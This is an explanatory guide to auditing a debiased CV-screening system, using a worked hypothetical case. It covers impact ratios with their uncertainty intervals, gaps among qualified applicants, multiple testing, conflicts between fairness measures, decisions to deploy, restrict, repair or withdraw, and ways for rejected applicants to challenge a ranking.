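An employer should read each result with its margin of error, and should not let an acceptable impact ratio outweigh a poor result for qualified applicants. In the invented case below, a debiased system passes the four-fifths rule but shortlists 45% of the qualified men and only 31% of the qualified women. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the evidence is strong enough that the employer should stop rejecting people on the system's ranking alone. The employer should also repeat the audit after any change to the model, job, applicant pool or cutoff, and give rejected applicants a way to have a person read their CV.

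### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,000 applications for one kind of job, and its debiased system shortlists 100 of them. An independent panel reads all 1,000 CVs without seeing the system's scores and decides which applicants are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 64 | 36 |
| Qualified, according to the panel | 120 (20%) | 100 (25%) |
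| Qualified and shortlisted | 54 | 31 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 10 | 5 |

The selection rates are 64/600 = 10.7% for men and 36/400 = 9.0% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.84. Among qualified applicants, the system shortlists 54/120 = 45% of the men and 31/100 = 31% of the women, a gap of 14 percentage points.

Another 1,000 applicants would give somewhat different figures. A 95% interval shows roughly which true values are compatible with the data. For the impact ratio, auditors usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

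standard error = √(1/36 − 1/400 + 1/64 − 1/600) = 0.198

interval = exp(ln 0.844 ± 1.96 × 0.198) = 0.57 to 1.24

For the qualified-applicant gap, the calculation is

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55/120 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) = 0.065

interval = 14 ± 1.96 × 6.5 = about 1 to 27 points

The impact ratio is above 0.80, but the data are also compatible with a system that selects women at little more than half the rate of men, or at a rate 24% higher than men's. The qualified-applicant gap is uncertain too, though every value in its interval disadvantages women.

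### Why the two measures disagree

A larger share of the women who applied were qualified than of the men, and the impact ratio does not adjust for that. Suppose only 20% of the women had been qualified, as with the men, and the system had shortlisted qualified and unqualified women at the same rates as now. It would have shortlisted 0.20 × 31% + 0.80 × 1.7% = 7.5% of the women, giving an impact ratio of 0.71. The system passes the four-fifths rule only because the larger share of qualified women offset each qualified woman's lower chance of being shortlisted.

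The system is otherwise good at selecting qualified people. A random shortlist of 100 would contain about 22 of them, and this one contains 85. If the system had shortlisted qualified men and women at the same rate, those 85 would have been about 46 men and 39 women. Instead they were 54 men and 31 women, so in effect about eight places went to qualified men rather than qualified women.

An employer that followed up only shortlisted applicants would miss this. Among them, 84% of the men and 86% of the women are qualified, so the women look slightly better served. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that this share, called precision, is often the easiest measure to obtain, because nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have done.

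### What 1,000 applicants can show

If 100 people were shortlisted from this pool, a system that gave everyone the same chance would still produce a ratio below 0.80, against one sex or the other, about a quarter of the time. A system with a true ratio of 0.70 would pass about a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* also found that, in general, the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and flags many fair procedures.

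Requiring statistical significance would not solve the problem. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the 1978 guidelines explains that the agencies preferred a rule of thumb because significance tests often miss large real differences in small samples. If the selection rates in the worked case stayed the same, the employer would need about 5,200 applicants for the interval to exclude 1.00, and about 53,000 for it to exclude 0.80.

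With thousands of applicants, by contrast, even minor differences become statistically significant, as *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) notes. If 10.0% of 50,000 men and 9.5% of 50,000 women were selected, the difference would be statistically significant, although the impact ratio would be 0.95. A report therefore needs to give the size of a gap as well as its p-value.

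Groups defined by two attributes are usually too small to support a firm conclusion. Suppose the system shortlists 3 of 38 Black women and 53 of 500 white men. The impact ratio is 0.74, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.27. If one more Black woman had been shortlisted in place of a white man, Black women would have had the higher selection rate. The EEOC generally considers it inappropriate to act on a difference that one such swap would reverse, unless the pattern continues over time.

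The same guidance does not require employers to compare such subgroups, on the assumption that neutral procedures are unlikely to harm a subgroup without harming a larger group. Wilson and Caliskan's results for Black men show why an audit of embeddings shouldn't rely on that assumption. The auditor should report a small group's result as inconclusive, add data from later hiring rounds for the same job, and rely more on counterfactual tests, which do not need many real applicants from the group.

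Combining data from different jobs can hide a gap in any screening system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions, all screened by pymetrics, which tries to debias every model it builds. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Of the positions with enough data to examine separately, 17.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. The favourable study by Kassir and colleagues had combined the positions. The pymetrics models scored people on computer games, so these percentages are weak evidence about CV embeddings.

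Some of those positions would have shown adverse impact by chance. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the strictest limit to the smallest. This reduced the share of positions with adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6%.

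In the worked case, the p-value for the qualified-applicant gap is about 0.03. That is persuasive if the auditor chose this gap as the main test in advance. If it was the smallest of ten p-values and the rest were above 0.05, the correction for multiple testing would require a value below 0.005, and the gap would not count as confirmed.

### If the panel is wrong

These intervals account for chance variation among applicants but not for mistakes by the panel. An auditor can check how many mistakes would change the conclusion. The panel judged 69 of the rejected women to be qualified. If four of them were really unqualified, and every other judgement was correct, the interval for the gap would include zero and the gap would no longer be statistically significant. The panel would have to be wrong about 31 of the 69 to eliminate the 14-point gap itself, so the estimate is fairly robust to such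 mistakes.

Random mistakes by the panel are more likely to hide a gap than to create one. The system shortlists about 2% of unqualified applicants of either sex, so wrongly counting unqualified people as qualified pulls both groups' shortlisting rates towards 2% and narrows the gap. Systematic mistakes can widen or narrow the measured gap. For example, if the panel undervalues the same experience as past recruiters did, it will call the women whom the system wrongly rejects unqualified, so the audit will not count them. Two people should judge each CV independently, and the auditor should recalculate the gap using only the CVs on which they agree.

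### Reporting both likelihood and severity

A reader deciding whether to use a system needs to know both how often it disadvantages a group and by how much. Wilson and Caliskan's study of names on CVs reported the two separately.

In their risk-science re-analysis of that study, Wilson and colleagues put the two together for white and Black men. They took the top 50 candidates that one model, GritLM, chose and divided the lower selection rate by the higher.

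| Result | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Average ratio of 0.763 (95% interval 0.759 to 0.768) | The average is just below the four-fifths threshold |
| Individual ratios from 0.042 to 1.0 | Some rankings almost exclude one group, and others treat the two equally |
| Ratio below 0.80 in 55.4% of cases | More than half of the rankings cross the usual threshold |
| Ratio below 0.666 in 20.7% of cases | About a fifth cross a stricter threshold based on statistical significance |

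Changing the threshold lowers the apparent likelihood of harm from 55% to 21%, although the rankings stay the same, so a report should give both figures or justify the threshold it chose. The narrow interval around the average is also easy to misread. The researchers' proposed "AI Risk Report Card" describes the uncertainty as "minimal variability", which is true of the average, but an employer with one vacancy faces the full range, from 0.042 to 1.0.

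The 55% should also be compared with what chance would produce. The ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, so chance can only push it below 1. If someone filled 50 places by tossing a coin between two groups of equal size, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.80 in 48% of shortlists. But coin tosses would almost never produce a ratio of 0.042, so the extreme rankings are better evidence of bias than the 55%.

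Researchers often leave out uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues found no measure of variability in 21 of 28 sets of results from earlier hiring studies. An auditor who treats all true values as equally plausible before the audit could report the following for the worked case.

| Measure | Estimate | Likelihood of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 39% chance that the true ratio is below 0.80 |
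| Qualified-applicant gap | 14 points | 92% chance that women's true disadvantage exceeds 5 points |

An employer is likely to react very differently to "passes the four-fifths rule" than to "39% chance of failing it", although both describe the same data.

### When fairness measures conflict

Some disagreement between measures is unavoidable when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. For any group,

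selection rate × precision = share qualified × share of qualified applicants who pass

because both sides equal the share of the group who are qualified and shortlisted. Suppose the system selected exactly 10% of men and 10% of women, with a precision of 85% for both. It would then shortlist 42.5% of the qualified men but 34% of the qualified women. A perfect impact ratio would still leave a gap of 8.5 points.

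If the system gave qualified men and women the same chance of selection, and did the same for unqualified men and women, it would select 11.1% of the women and 9.3% of the men. This assumes it still selected the same total numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants. The impact ratio would be 0.83, with men now at a disadvantage. Judged by that ratio alone, the system would look slightly worse than before, although the gap between qualified men and women had disappeared.

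Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a general version of this conflict in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They consider three aims: equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, no useful score can exactly meet more than one of these aims unless it predicts perfectly. They also prove that passing any finite list of fairness tests doesn't rule out a difference between the groups that the list doesn't cover.

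Vendors could misuse such theorems to excuse any gap, but the same paper shows how much unfairness is mathematically unavoidable. The calculation takes the difference in selection rates between the groups and adds the larger of two further gaps, the one among qualified applicants and the one among unqualified applicants. This total must be at least the difference in the shares qualified, multiplied by the difference between a qualified and an unqualified person's chances of selection. In the worked case, using the men's figures, the minimum is 5 points × (0.45 − 0.02), or about 2 points. The actual total is 1.7 + 14 = 15.7 points, so the theorem explains only a small part of the problem.

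The employer must still choose which measure matters most. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a screening test leads to a second look, the priority may be an equal share of wrongly rejected people in each group. CV screening is usually such a test, which favours using the qualified-applicant gap. Selection rates deserve more weight if nobody can judge qualifications reliably, or if the job criteria themselves may be unfair.

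This is a judgement about whose mistakes matter, so neither the vendor nor the auditor should make it alone. The employer is responsible for the decision and should make it before seeing the results, after consulting people who represent applicants and employees, including groups the system might disadvantage. Lawyers should set out the legal limits. For example, separate cutoffs for men and women could close the gap, but American law forbids them in employment tests. The employer also can't avoid liability by choosing a measure other than the selection rates a court would examine.

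### Deploy, restrict, repair or withdraw

Deciding how to act on a measured gap takes more than knowing its size. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose also weighing the probability that the gap exceeds a chosen limit, the width of its uncertainty interval and the number of people in the smaller group. They applied this method to 38 audits of standard datasets. A rule based only on the size of the gap would have led to a correction in 32 of them. Under their method, eight of those 32 warranted a correction, 20 needed more data and four needed monitoring.

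In simulations, the method also reduced both false alarms and missed bias. It performed worst when real bias was rare, because it kept collecting evidence for too long. None of the audits covered a hiring system in use, and the right decision in each was unknown, so the shift from 32 to eight shows that the method is more cautious, but not that it is more accurate. That caution harms applicants if the employer keeps rejecting them while it collects data, so the employer should restrict the system during that time.

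| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The intervals rule out gaps larger than the limits set in advance, the system finds qualified people at least as well as the realistic alternative, and recruiters will use it as tested |
| Restrict | The results are inconclusive, or good for only some jobs; recruiters can use the ranking to decide what to read first, but not to reject anyone |
| Repair | The audit has identified a likely cause that the vendor or employer can fix, and new applicants are available for a fresh test |
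| Withdraw | A serious gap persists after repair, the system cannot recognise better candidates, the vendor blocks essential tests, or a simpler method works as well with a smaller gap |

The employer in the worked case should restrict the system immediately. Recruiters could read the CVs below rank 100, or at least a large random sample of them, while the auditor runs the same applicants through the original and scrubbed versions. If either version finds as many qualified people with a smaller gap, the employer should switch to it. Similarly, under the 1978 guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, employers should use the method with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid.

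A repaired system should be tested on applicants whose data was not used to find or fix the fault, because a developer can adjust a system until it passes on familiar data. The employer should also reconsider the people the faulty version rejected or, if the posts are closed, invite them to apply for similar ones.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit result applies to one combination of model, job, applicant pool and cutoff.

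| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Model, including the debiasing map, parser, scoring model or prompt | The new version may use different proxies or rank the same CVs differently |
| Job or its requirements | Men's and women's relevant experience may differ in other ways |
| Applicant pool, for example after advertising in a new place | The impact ratio can change even if the system treats equally qualified people as before, as the drop from 0.84 to 0.71 showed |
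| Cutoff or use of the scores | A gap that is small in the top 200 may be large in the top 50 |

Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence that justifies using a test to pass or fail people may not justify using it to rank them. An employer that first uses software to remove clearly unsuitable CVs, and later uses it to pick the top 20 for interview, has changed the use even if the software is identical.

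For a minor update, the vendor can first rescore a stored set of CVs. If the shortlist and the gaps between groups barely change, a full audit may be unnecessary. The employer should decide before the update how much change would require one. It should also repeat the full audit periodically, even if each update changes little, because many small changes can add up.

### Monitoring between audits

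The employer should record selection rates for each job and group after every round, and have assessors read a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores. The sample matters more than the rates because it can reveal qualified people the system missed. Even if the system is fair, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A running total for each job, with a limit that allows for repeated checks, is therefore more reliable than reacting to each month's result.

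The employer should suspend automatic rejections without waiting for statistics after events such as a parser starting to lose part of the text, an unannounced change of model, or a round in which a group with many applicants has nobody on the shortlist.

### Letting applicants challenge a rejection

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. The article is an opinion piece, but the warning fits embeddings well, because an applicant who is told that their CV had a similarity score of 0.71 has nothing to dispute.

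An applicant's challenge to a ranking should start with the CV rather than the score. The employer should tell applicants that software ranked them, show them the text and qualifications it extracted, and let them correct mistakes. A recruiter who hasn't seen the score should then read the CV against the job's requirements, with the authority to put the applicant back into the process before the post is filled. Applicants should be able to ask for this without proving discrimination, since they can't see how anyone else fared. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers should give applicants a reasonable opportunity to retake a test, which is a modest precedent for such a review.

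Many challenges will fail for legitimate reasons. The worked case has 220 qualified applicants for 100 places, so even a perfect system would reject 120 of them. The reviewer should say whether the applicant met the requirements, to distinguish losing to strong competition from an error by the system.

Corrections also need to reach the vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one company, and pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than chance would predict. If a CV vendor also stores parsed text or embeddings, an error that one employer corrects could still harm the applicant with other employers.

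The employer should record how many challenges to rejections succeed and what went wrong, by job and, where applicants have volunteered the information, by group. Successful challenges can expose a fault quickly, but a lack of them is weak evidence that the system is fair, because many wrongly rejected applicants will never ask for a review.
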